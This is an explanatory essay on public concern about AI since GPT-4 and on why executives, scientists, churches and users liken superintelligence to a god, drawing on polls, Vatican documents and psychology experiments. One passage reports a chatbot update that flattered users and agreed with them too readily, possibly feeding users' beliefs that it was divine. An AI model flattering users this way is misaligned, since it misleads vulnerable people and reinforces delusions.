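OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. A later analysis put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, because OpenAI's comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of the model. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that the share of neutral posts about AI on the Chinese social network Weibo fell significantly after GPT-4's release.

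Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter raised the prospect of propaganda and lost jobs, and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Musk, who had registered a new AI company earlier in March. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

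The leading laboratories did not pause their work, and critics attacked the letter for opposing reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had earlier called language models "stochastic parrots", replied that it spread hype by treating the systems as powerful minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed a pause because he thought it would hold back useful research.

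In April the investor Ian Hogarth called for a slower race to "God-like AI", and on 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention a pause, so people building the most powerful systems could sign it without promising to do anything differently.

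Some critics saw a commercial motive. They argued that saying a company's product might end humanity makes the product sound powerful, and that the licensing rules Altman had proposed to the US Senate two weeks earlier would be harder for small competitors to meet. This is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but a much weaker reason to discount those of Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or Bengio, a university professor.

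Others objected that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Data from Ryazanov and colleagues, which run to the end of May 2023, give his reply some support. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, but worry about specific dangers such as fraud and abuse grew as well.

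### Public concern to 2026

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table combines the survey dates from Pew Research Center (2026) with the age groups from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

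| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
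| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. The December survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before most people could have tried it, so it's a good baseline. The 2021 question was longer and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples of AI, but the result hardly changed when Pew shortened it. Since 2023 the overall figure has moved by no more than two points from one survey to the next, which could be chance.

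TechNewsWorld quotes an analyst named Castro, who thinks concern rose because people now mean something different by "AI". He says they were not thinking about large language models in 2021. He is probably right, but ChatGPT largely caused that change, so his explanation describes one way the chatbot could have increased concern.

Most of the people who became concerned had probably never used ChatGPT. Only 18% of American adults had used it in 2023, according to Gottfried and colleagues. News coverage, the letters and other people's accounts are more likely causes of their concern, though the polls can't separate them.

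In Switzerland, the share of news articles that mention AI tripled, and acceptance of AI fell. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 people there in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023. The surveys asked whether using AI was acceptable in seven kinds of decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%.

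Pew's overall figure for concern has held steady since 2023, but concern fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. Worry about jobs may partly explain the rise among younger adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% to 73%.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found a temporary improvement in attitudes toward AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%. Pew found no comparable improvement up to 2025, perhaps because someone can think AI does equal harm and good and still feel more concerned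 than excited. Gallup found the sharpest recent change among adults under 30, 47% of whom thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024.

Gallup also asked people to compare AI's performance with humans', which comes closer to measuring perceived progress. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change was towards saying AI did about as well as people, and Americans still rated it below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. GPT-5 had scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the public's estimate of what AI could do had risen by only a few points.

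## 2023 to 2026: who describes superintelligence as a god

Americans' ratings of AI's abilities changed little between 2023 and 2026, but several of the best-known people in the industry compared AI to a god during that time. Some meant the comparison as a warning, others meant it as a promise, and a few were mocking colleagues who talked that way, but nobody in the table below claimed to worship a machine.

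| Date | Speaker | Words | Setting | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | Ian Hogarth | "God-like AI" | Essay in the Financial Times | Warning |
| 17 April 2023 | Elon Musk | "basically a digital god" | Fox News interview | Warning about Google |
| November 2023 | Sam Altman | "magic intelligence in the sky" | Financial Times interview | Promise |
| 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg | "creating God or something" | Podcast | Mockery |
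| September 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | "It really is godlike" | Associated Press interview | Warning |
| 1 December 2026 | Elon Musk | "somewhat godlike" | Tablet magazine's podcast | Prediction that others will worship AI |

### Warnings

Hogarth, a British investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies, thought "AGI" was too bland a name for what the laboratories were trying to build. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that it did not exist yet but might be "beyond our control or understanding" and could destroy the human race. The comparison drew on God's power and mystery but not God's goodness. He wanted governments to slow the race between companies and to confine the most dangerous research to a secure shared facility. Two months later the British government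 appointed him to lead its new AI taskforce.

Musk's "digital god" remark is less direct evidence than the headlines suggested. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* reports that he was recalling late-night conversations with Larry Page from years earlier. According to Musk, Page wanted "digital super-intelligence, basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible". The words "if you will" suggest that the comparison was Musk's own. Musk also had a competing product to promote, TruthGPT. He announced plans for it in the same interview, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* (2023).

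Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supports another part of Musk's story. He wrote in his book *Life 3.0* that Page had called Musk a "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. This is evidence of Page's sympathies, but not of whether he thought of AI as a god. In public, Page claimed something like God's knowledge for a search engine, but his language was closer to a product description, with no hint of worship. In 2006 he told a conference in London that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world" and instantly return exactly the right thing.

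Musk later used the phrase "digital god" as a joke. At a New York Times conference in November 2023, an interviewer asked him about lawsuits over the use of copyrighted writing to train AI. He replied that by the time the courts decided them, people would have a digital god to ask. Judges issued the first rulings in 2025, before anyone had built such a system.

Hinton's remark appears in *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), an Associated Press article about religious language in Silicon Valley. He said the aim was to "wake people up" so that the public would press politicians to act. The article gives his four words without the question he was answering, so "it" could mean the systems of 2025 or the ones he expects. The claim is hard to defend for the systems of 2025, since GPT-5, released the month before, fell well short of an educated adult on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. In another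 remark to Fauria, Hinton put people in the role of creator, saying that religion will be in trouble if we create beings that think for themselves, because we may stop believing that God made us in his image.

Religious words about AI often concern its effect on history more than its powers. The musician Grimes called AI "bigger than Jesus", according to Consequence's *Grimes Calls AI “Bigger Than Jesus”*, and the most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen. She compared its effect on society to the spread of monotheism through the Western world. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. He doesn't cast AI itself as a god or devil, and mainly fears a ruler who uses people's fear of dangers such as AI to take power by promising to protect them.

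### Promises

Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI's single product was "magic intelligence in the sky", and that ChatGPT and its other services were only channels for delivering it. He was hoping for more investment from Microsoft at the time. Fauria includes the phrase among her examples of language people once reserved for the divine. It may have been partly a play on cloud computing, since customers reach OpenAI's models over the internet. The phrase has little theological content, but to investors it implies almost unlimited usefulness.

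Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines, is a much clearer case. Fauria asked him whether AI was his religion, and he eventually said yes. He expects that by 2045 people will have "multiplied our own intelligence a millionfold". Starting from 2025, that would mean doubling it every year for twenty years. Kurzweil promises that people themselves will gain godlike powers, so he needs no separate machine to worship. Tegmark told Fauria that the scientific case for this was no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

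The podcast host Joe Rogan has suggested that Jesus could return as an AI. The Irish Times' *You don't think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* (2025) quotes him arguing that Jesus was born of a virgin mother and asking, "And what is more virgin than a computer?" The argument relies on a pun on "virgin" and is no evidence that a computer could save anyone. Many people will have heard it, because Rogan has one of the largest podcast audiences in the world.

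### Insiders who dislike the comparison

Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast that other technology executives who want to build "one true AI" talk almost as if they think they are creating God. He was promoting Meta's own AI products, and he wanted many companies and individuals to have their own AI systems. A year later he was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, so he evidently did not object to superintelligence if it was widely available.

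Fortune reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, called his competitors' interest in surpassing humans a "very religious" fascination. He told the New York Times that he was an atheist and therefore didn't believe in AGI. Whether anyone can build AGI, however, doesn't depend on how religious its promoters sound.

Tegmark criticises the same executives, but he thinks superintelligence is a real danger. He told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were like "modern-day prophets" with different versions of the Gospel. He said each of them tells the public that AI is so dangerous that he has to build it and nobody else should. Tegmark would like AI as a tool for curing diseases, but he called the race beyond that a "pseudoreligious pursuit".

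Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected to religious talk about AI in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that he was often put off by AI leaders who describe the future as though each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own and to view practical goals "in essentially religious terms".

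The same essay makes promises that sound like salvation, and readers may understandably hear a prophet in them. It predicts that if all goes well, AI could help defeat most diseases within five to ten years of its arrival. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that most people alive today might live as long as they want, though he adds that biology may not allow it. The essay's title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over humanity. But Amodei also explains how the benefits would arrive, so his large claim about research can be tested. He pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" whose discoveries still have to wait for experiments and clinical trials.

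By October 2026 Altman was objecting too, posting that he was "very uncomfortable about people trying to ascribe religious force" to AI models and calling it a real safety issue, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Tim Higgins carried in Mint. He was also distancing OpenAI from Anthropic. The New York Times had just reported that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. Altman had a commercial reason to speak up, but his worry is sensible, because someone who thinks a model's answers are sacred is unlikely to check them.

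### What the churches object to

Religious critics object both to treating AI as a god and to the power of the companies that build it. Either objection could be right without the other, since a safe, publicly owned AI could still become an idol, and a company could dominate an economy with an AI that nobody worships.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, contains the fullest argument about idolatry. Willison (2025) reproduces a passage about people who turn to AI "in search of meaning or fulfillment" as society loses touch with religion. The note then calls it idolatry to replace God with something people have made. It adds that AI may be more tempting than older idols because it appears to speak, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot.

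In a passage quoted by Aleteia (2025), the Vatican's note calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and points out that it makes mistakes. The Vatican argues that people who treat AI as greater than themselves end up worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. Unlike Hinton's warning, which depends on machines surpassing people, this one would hold even if AI never improved again, so it is not religious support for forecasts of superintelligence.

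*Antiqua et nova* also warns that large companies could use their social and political influence to manipulate people's consciences and the democratic process. This objection would make sense to a nonreligious reader, and governments can act on it, for example through competition law. They can do much less about idolatry, at least in countries with freedom of worship.

Pope Leo XIV took up both themes in *Magnifica humanitas*, the first encyclical, or major teaching letter, of his papacy. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The new encyclical begins with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city where God and humanity live together, Piro reports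 in *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026). In Genesis, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their languages. According to the Vatican's summary, Leo contrasts the tower with the rebuilding of Jerusalem.

Babel is a story about the pride of people who build a technology. The builders in Genesis don't worship the tower, but they go wrong by trying to make themselves secure without God. Pope Leo makes the same point when he warns against "building a future that excludes God", a phrase in the opening lines of The Dialog's *Pope Leo’s AI encyclical — Magnifica Humanitas — warns of dehumanization* (2026). Palladium connects this warning with the serpent's promise to Eve that "ye shall be as gods". In all these images, the people who build the machine are trying to be gods, and the machine itself is not the god.

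Babel also suits the complaint about concentrated power, because a tower needs someone in charge of it. According to the headline of Piro's article, AI must serve humanity and "not concentrate power". The launch was an odd setting for that message, because Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside the Pope, and Palladium puts the company's value at $965 billion. Olah said Anthropic needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", an admission that commercial pressure affects companies like his. But his presence also gave Anthropic some of the Church's respectability.

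American evangelicals have put more weight on human dignity and regulation. In October 2025 Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, joined other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome to sign a statement on AI ethics. They asked for AI to stay under human control, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Kim (2026) writes, "We must shape AI before it shapes us," in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, whose five principles include accuracy and transparency.

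Earlier guidance from the National Association of Evangelicals starts from Genesis, where God makes humans in his own image, and concludes that AI must respect their dignity. It also discusses a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, and lists protecting state regulation among the association's aims. The association issued a formal policy statement on AI in autumn 2026. Mint quotes Kim's explanation that the technology raises the question of "what does it mean to be human?" None of this accuses anyone of worshipping a machine. The evangelist Alex McFarland is milder still, saying in *Is AI humanity’s path to Godhood?* (McFarland, 2026) that advanced technology is about "responsibly participating in creation" and not about becoming God.

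Higgins also describes a sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, where Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people. "AI wants to be God," Hutchinson told them, and he connected AI surveillance with the Book of Revelation. He goes further than the Vatican's documents by attributing an ambition to the machine itself. Hutchinson said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. When people hear others predicting doom, he said, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". If so, people who give warnings like Hinton's may reinforce beliefs about the end of the world that they don't share.

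Hutchinson nevertheless hopes that AI will find cures for diseases, and he doesn't want America to slow down and let China get ahead. He preached on the same image of a god that Hogarth used to argue for a slower race, so describing AI as godlike needn't lead to any particular policy. His example comes from one small congregation and can't show what American pastors in general think.

Surveys by the research company Barna suggest that many Christians already use AI in their religious lives but worry about the consequences. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports a November 2025 poll of 1,514 American adults and a separate poll of 442 Protestant pastors. Among practising Christians, 48% trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, but 83% feared that it could misinterpret scripture and 73% that relying on it could cost people their faith.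 Trusting a chatbot's spiritual advice doesn't mean worshipping it, since people also trust books and pastors.

### Reports of worship

Musk thinks people will probably come to actually worship AI. Tablet, an American Jewish magazine, released a preview of its interview with him on 29 November 2026 and the full episode two days later. The interview opened *God Coded*, a series in which technology leaders discuss their beliefs about God, so the host chose the religious subject. When the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked whether people were "idolatrous" about AI, Musk replied, "Well, if we're not now, we probably will be," according to IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026). Musk also told an old AI joke from a 1954 story by Fredric Brown, in which a computer is asked whether there is a God and answers that there is now.

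Freedom Bunker (2026), a website that reposted an account of the interview, has the longest version of Musk's answer. He said that a superintelligence would "seem probably somewhat godlike" and that some people would therefore worship it. The word "seem" makes this a prediction about how people will react. He also said that people will worship practically anything. If he's right, worship of an AI would be very weak evidence of how capable it was.

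Musk also called people gods. Tesla is building its Optimus robot in human form, and he said, "To Optimus, we are the gods." By that standard, a god only has to have made something. *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), an account of the interview in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that Musk doubts whether the creator of the universe cares what happens to each person. His idea of God is therefore much more limited than the God of classical theism.

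Some people had reportedly begun to treat chatbots as divine well before this interview. In May 2025 Rolling Stone published a teacher's account of her partner, who spent hours with ChatGPT and came to believe it was teaching him to talk to God. At other times he thought the chatbot was God, or that he himself was. The following month the website Futurism described a man who, according to his former wife, called ChatGPT "Mama" and announced that he was the messiah of a new AI religion.

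Partners see behaviour that nobody else does, but they are distressed and may misunderstand what the other person believes. Some people believe the chatbot is a god, and others that it is a messenger or has revealed their own divine mission. The stories often include signs of mental illness, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused a delusion, encouraged an existing one or only supplied its subject.

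In 2025 Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and several colleagues reviewed reported cases of delusions involving chatbots. One recurring theme was a belief that the AI was conscious or godlike. Most of the cases came from news reports and online posts, and the review did not independently confirm them.

Chatbots can encourage such ideas, and a user who suspects that he is a prophet will probably prefer a reply that agrees with him. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings.

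There is no reliable count of people who think a chatbot is divine, though the individual reports are numerous and similar enough that some people probably do. Giatti (2025), in *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*, mentions "cult-like movements that worship ChatGPT", but only in passing. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate covers every kind of psychosis and mania, whatever the cause, and leaves out anyone who worships a chatbot without being ill, so it doesn't show how many people think a chatbot is divine.

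## Why superintelligence resembles a god: explanations and experiments

Most people who compare AI to a god don't worship it, so something else must explain the comparison. It may come from Christian ideas about the end of history, or it may serve the interests of the companies that build AI. It may also follow from the idea of superintelligence itself, since any mind far more intelligent than ours would share some of a god's attributes. All three explanations could be partly true, and each accounts for a different part of the image.

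### A Christian inheritance

Robert Geraci has made the best-known case for inheritance. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics: people feel out of place in the world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. In the books by Moravec and Kurzweil, the trouble with this world is that brains learn slowly and bodies die. The new world is a universe of computation, which people enter by copying their minds into machines.

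Some beliefs about the future of technology also resemble Christian prophecy in their order of events. In one Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares this with the belief that technology will first turn the Earth into a paradise and then eliminate biological life.

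Geraci told Fauria that writers like Kurzweil replace God with "cosmic science laws". On this reading, the steady growth of computing power guarantees the happy ending, as God's promise once did, and the intelligent machines are more like the inhabitants of heaven than like God.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci makes the stronger claim that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ones. A similarity between two stories is weak evidence that one caused the other. Documents showing how the idea spread would strengthen the case, as would a finding that the image is rarer where Christianity has had little influence.

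Some evidence shows how the idea spread. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes how Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, came to believe that technology was building a planetary "brain" that would push the old humanity aside. Teilhard was open about the religious roots of this idea. The religious influence on Moravec is less direct, because Geraci traces his ideas to science-fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke. In an example from another culture, Ke Jie compared AlphaGo to a god of Go, an image from the game's own traditions. This is only one case, but his comparison had nothing to do with the end of the world.

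In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds that warnings and promises about AI follow the same six-stage plot: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment brings the troubles and a superintelligence threatens extinction. An engineer then rescues humanity by solving the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI's goals match human values.

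This plot also fits warnings that didn't come from religion and proved correct. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists later found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut the use of the gases. This story has every part of the plot except the utopia, so finding the plot in forecasts about AI is weak evidence of where those forecasts came from.

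The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the image fills a need for meaning that religion used to meet, and calls such hopes a "secular religion" created by twentieth-century atheists whose lives lacked that meaning. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, quotes and questions this charge in the Social Science Research Council's August 2026 essay *Beginning the intelligence age*. Torres grew up among evangelicals preoccupied with the apocalypse, later joined the people who look forward to superintelligence, and then turned against them. Torres therefore knows both groups well, but may also be quick to see similarities between them.

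Some religious people share these hopes. Teilhard was a priest, and *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) mentions a Mormon association for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Torres may be right that the hopes replace a lost religion for some atheists, but that can't explain why people who still have a religion hold them too.

Van Geuns objects that calling a belief a "secular religion" means accusing people of passing off a religion as science. Some people have openly wanted a religion. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Van Geuns prefers to use the term as a "guidepost" to places where people expect miracles from a coming age, and then asks what has to happen for that age to begin. In the case of AI, everything earlier generations wrote and drew becomes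 training material for systems that companies own and offer by subscription. This use of the term is fairer than Torres's and draws attention to the important issue of ownership, but it no longer explains why anyone holds the belief.

### Who gains from the image

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, offers a political explanation. He argues that company leaders first warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, then add that someone will build it anyway, perhaps someone less careful. The public then seems to need responsible builders, namely the people giving the warning, who need huge investments and little interference. The story also helps to justify high share prices, because ordinary profits hardly matter to a company said to be making humanity's last invention.

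O'Sullivan's best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The board, which belonged to a non-profit that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company dropped its talk of saving humanity as soon as it conflicted with investors' interests. But the employees may have thought the board was wrong. The episode shows who had power at OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence that executives talk about superintelligence to make money.

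The image of superintelligence as a god is too old to have come from commercial interest. A computer claimed to be God in a 1954 story by Fredric Brown, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, long before companies sought investment to build superintelligence. Commercial interest better explains how the idea spread. O'Sullivan stresses the role of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Its wealthy supporters paid for research on the dangers of superintelligence, and the movement encouraged its members to take jobs in government and the leading laboratories.

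O'Sullivan thinks the story helps companies avoid regulation, but one of his own examples counts against this. He points out that an American executive order of 2023 placed its most forceful obligations on the developers of the largest models, and warnings about superintelligence had helped to produce those obligations. The companies did escape them in the end, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

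People with nothing to sell, such as the preacher Joseph Hutchinson, also use the image of AI as a god. Altman and Amodei have both objected to religious talk about AI while raising money to build more powerful systems. Financial interest therefore better explains why executives emphasise AI's power than why anyone calls it a god.

### What the idea itself implies

The simplest explanation is that a superintelligence would actually resemble a god in some ways. Singler cites Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, who reduces the traditional God to unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere, three attributes that people often give to imagined superintelligences. A superintelligence's power and knowledge would have limits, but it would still know far more than we do, and we would be unable to follow much of its reasoning. It could therefore seem godlike to us, as an adult who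 produces meals and knows when it will rain probably does to a toddler.

Some enthusiasts have insisted that a superintelligence would differ from a god. In the early 2000s, members of online groups discussed Yudkowsky's idea of a "Sysop", an AI that would run the world much as a systems operator runs a computer network. In a 2002 list of questions and answers about the Sysop, Mitchell Howe denied that it was a god. He wrote that it would not expect worship or ask anyone to live in a particular way, had not created the universe, would take orders from mortals, and might never exist.

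Of the items on Howe's list, this explanation can account for great knowledge, great power and some mystery, but not for the roles of saviour, judge or object of worship. Speakers who add these roles probably take them from Christianity, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to describe superintelligence as a saviour.

Ideas that look inherited may also have arisen independently. Moynihan describes late medieval theologians, such as William of Ockham, who asked what God could do if nothing limited his freedom. They distinguished everything God could do from the orderly way he had chosen to act. Moynihan compares this with today's distinction between unaligned and aligned AI, and he likens a God of pure power to the hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. But anyone who asks what an almost unlimited agent might do is likely to reach similar answers. Octopuses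 and people separately evolved similar eyes in the same way, because both needed to solve the same problem. Thinking about what a superintelligence could do explains this resemblance at least as well as inheritance from theology does.

Reed adds that a superintelligence might actually acquire godlike power and so become dangerous. Singler replies that such scenarios are products of a culture full of apocalyptic stories and science fiction. Culture surely affects which dangers people imagine, as she says, but it doesn't affect whether a more intelligent machine would be more powerful.

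### Does the resemblance make the forecasts less likely?

Some writers treat the religious resemblance as a reason for doubt. Geraci argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that this resemblance calls into question whether transcendent machines are likely, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

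The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origins instead of the evidence for it. Cosmology provides an example. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a very dense beginning. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. After radio astronomers detected the faint radiation left over from that early state in the 1960s, most cosmologists accepted that Lemaître had been broadly right. Neither his religion nor the theory's resemblance to Genesis had been evidence for or against it.

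Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make another argument from origins, tracing the ideas behind AI development to eugenics. Van Geuns answers that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and that even statistics developed alongside it. Few people would give up statistics for that reason. The history is still a reason to check new work for the same prejudices, but critics have to show that the new work contains them.

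Geraci's appeal to the record of failed prophecies is better, because a poor record is some evidence. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. But the failure of every prediction of human extinction doesn't show that the danger was small, because nobody would be alive to read the list if one had come true. Most of the prophets also relied on scripture or visions, while Moravec relied on trends in computing. Simon, Newell and other researchers also argued from the progress of machines, so their failed predictions are more relevant and are a good reason to distrust precise dates.

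Geraci also has objections that don't depend on religion. He points out that exponential growth cannot continue for long because materials and money are limited. Writing in about 2018, when Kurzweil's team at Google was working on suggested replies to emails, he thought enthusiasts had not explained how such work would lead to godlike machines. Chatbots have since gone far beyond suggested replies, so the gap looks smaller now. Anyone who projects exponential growth decades ahead still needs to answer his objection about limits.

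The comparison with religion is most useful as a reason to check for motivated belief, which is believing something because one wants it to be true. Suppose you give a forecast a 10% chance of being right, and then an expert endorses it. If she endorses 80% of true forecasts and 20% of false ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to about 31%. Someone who longs for such forecasts to come true might endorse 90% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. His endorsement would multiply the odds by only 1.2 and raise the probability from 10% to about 12%. His motive is a good reason to give his endorsement little weight, but you should go below 10% only if he is more likely to endorse false forecasts than true ones.

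Researchers can test for some motives. If forecasters wanted superintelligence to save them from death, for example, their dates should tend to fall just within their own lifetimes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign of this pattern. This hope may still influence individual forecasters. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, hopes to live to see the transformation he expects by 2045.

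Moynihan suggests another possible explanation, drawing on a debate between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was only the Christian hope of salvation in disguise, so people had no right to call it rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that belief in progress had grounds of its own, because people could see discoveries accumulating. But Christianity, he argued, had taught Europeans to expect an answer to questions such as what history is for. When they stopped accepting the Christian answer, they looked for one in the idea of progress, which couldn't provide it.

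Blumenberg's reply suggests that a claim about AI deserves more suspicion if it answers an old religious question and the technical argument doesn't support it. Moynihan's example is the hope that a well-aligned AI would settle every moral question and bring history to a perfect final state. People would go on changing their values and disagreeing even if such a machine were far cleverer than any person.

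Extinction is a weaker substitute for religion. Moynihan points out that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas human extinction would leave a universe without morality. The machine in Bostrom's Riemann example doesn't judge or redeem anyone. By this test, the promises deserve more suspicion than the warnings. Moynihan's distinction is sound, though he has a professional reason to take the warnings seriously, as a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival.

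### Do ordinary people think of AI as a god?

All these explanations concern writers, executives and enthusiasts. Experiments and surveys give some idea of how other people think, though none includes a direct question about whether superintelligence would be a god.

*God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) reports two small studies in France. In the first, 76 psychology students, 63 of them women, answered the same questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions were adapted from a questionnaire about attitudes towards God. Six measured positive attitudes, such as a student's trust that the entity would protect them, and four measured anger and disappointment.

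The researchers then grouped the entities by how similar the students' answers were. AI and robots formed one group, which was closer to gods than to humans or animals. But most of the similarity between machines and gods was in the negative answers. Negative attitudes towards the two shared about 43% of their variation, compared with 7% for positive attitudes, so resentment of gods predicted resentment of machines much better than trust in gods predicted trust in machines. Some of the overlap in negative attitudes could come from students who thought it silly to be angry with either and gave both low scores.

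The second study tested for a less conscious connection. Forty-nine people decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters on a screen were real words. Half the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and half were neutral, such as "silhouette". Just before each one, the screen showed a word or phrase, called a prime, for a quarter of a second between two rows of hash signs. People recognise a word faster after a related one, so if machines make people think of gods, a prime about machines should speed up responses to the religious words. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

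| Prime | Neutral words | Religious words | Advantage for religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 662 | 603 | 59 |
| AI and robots | 652 | 593 | 59 |
| Humans and animals | 653 | 645 | 8 |
| Unrelated control | 662 | 660 | 2 |

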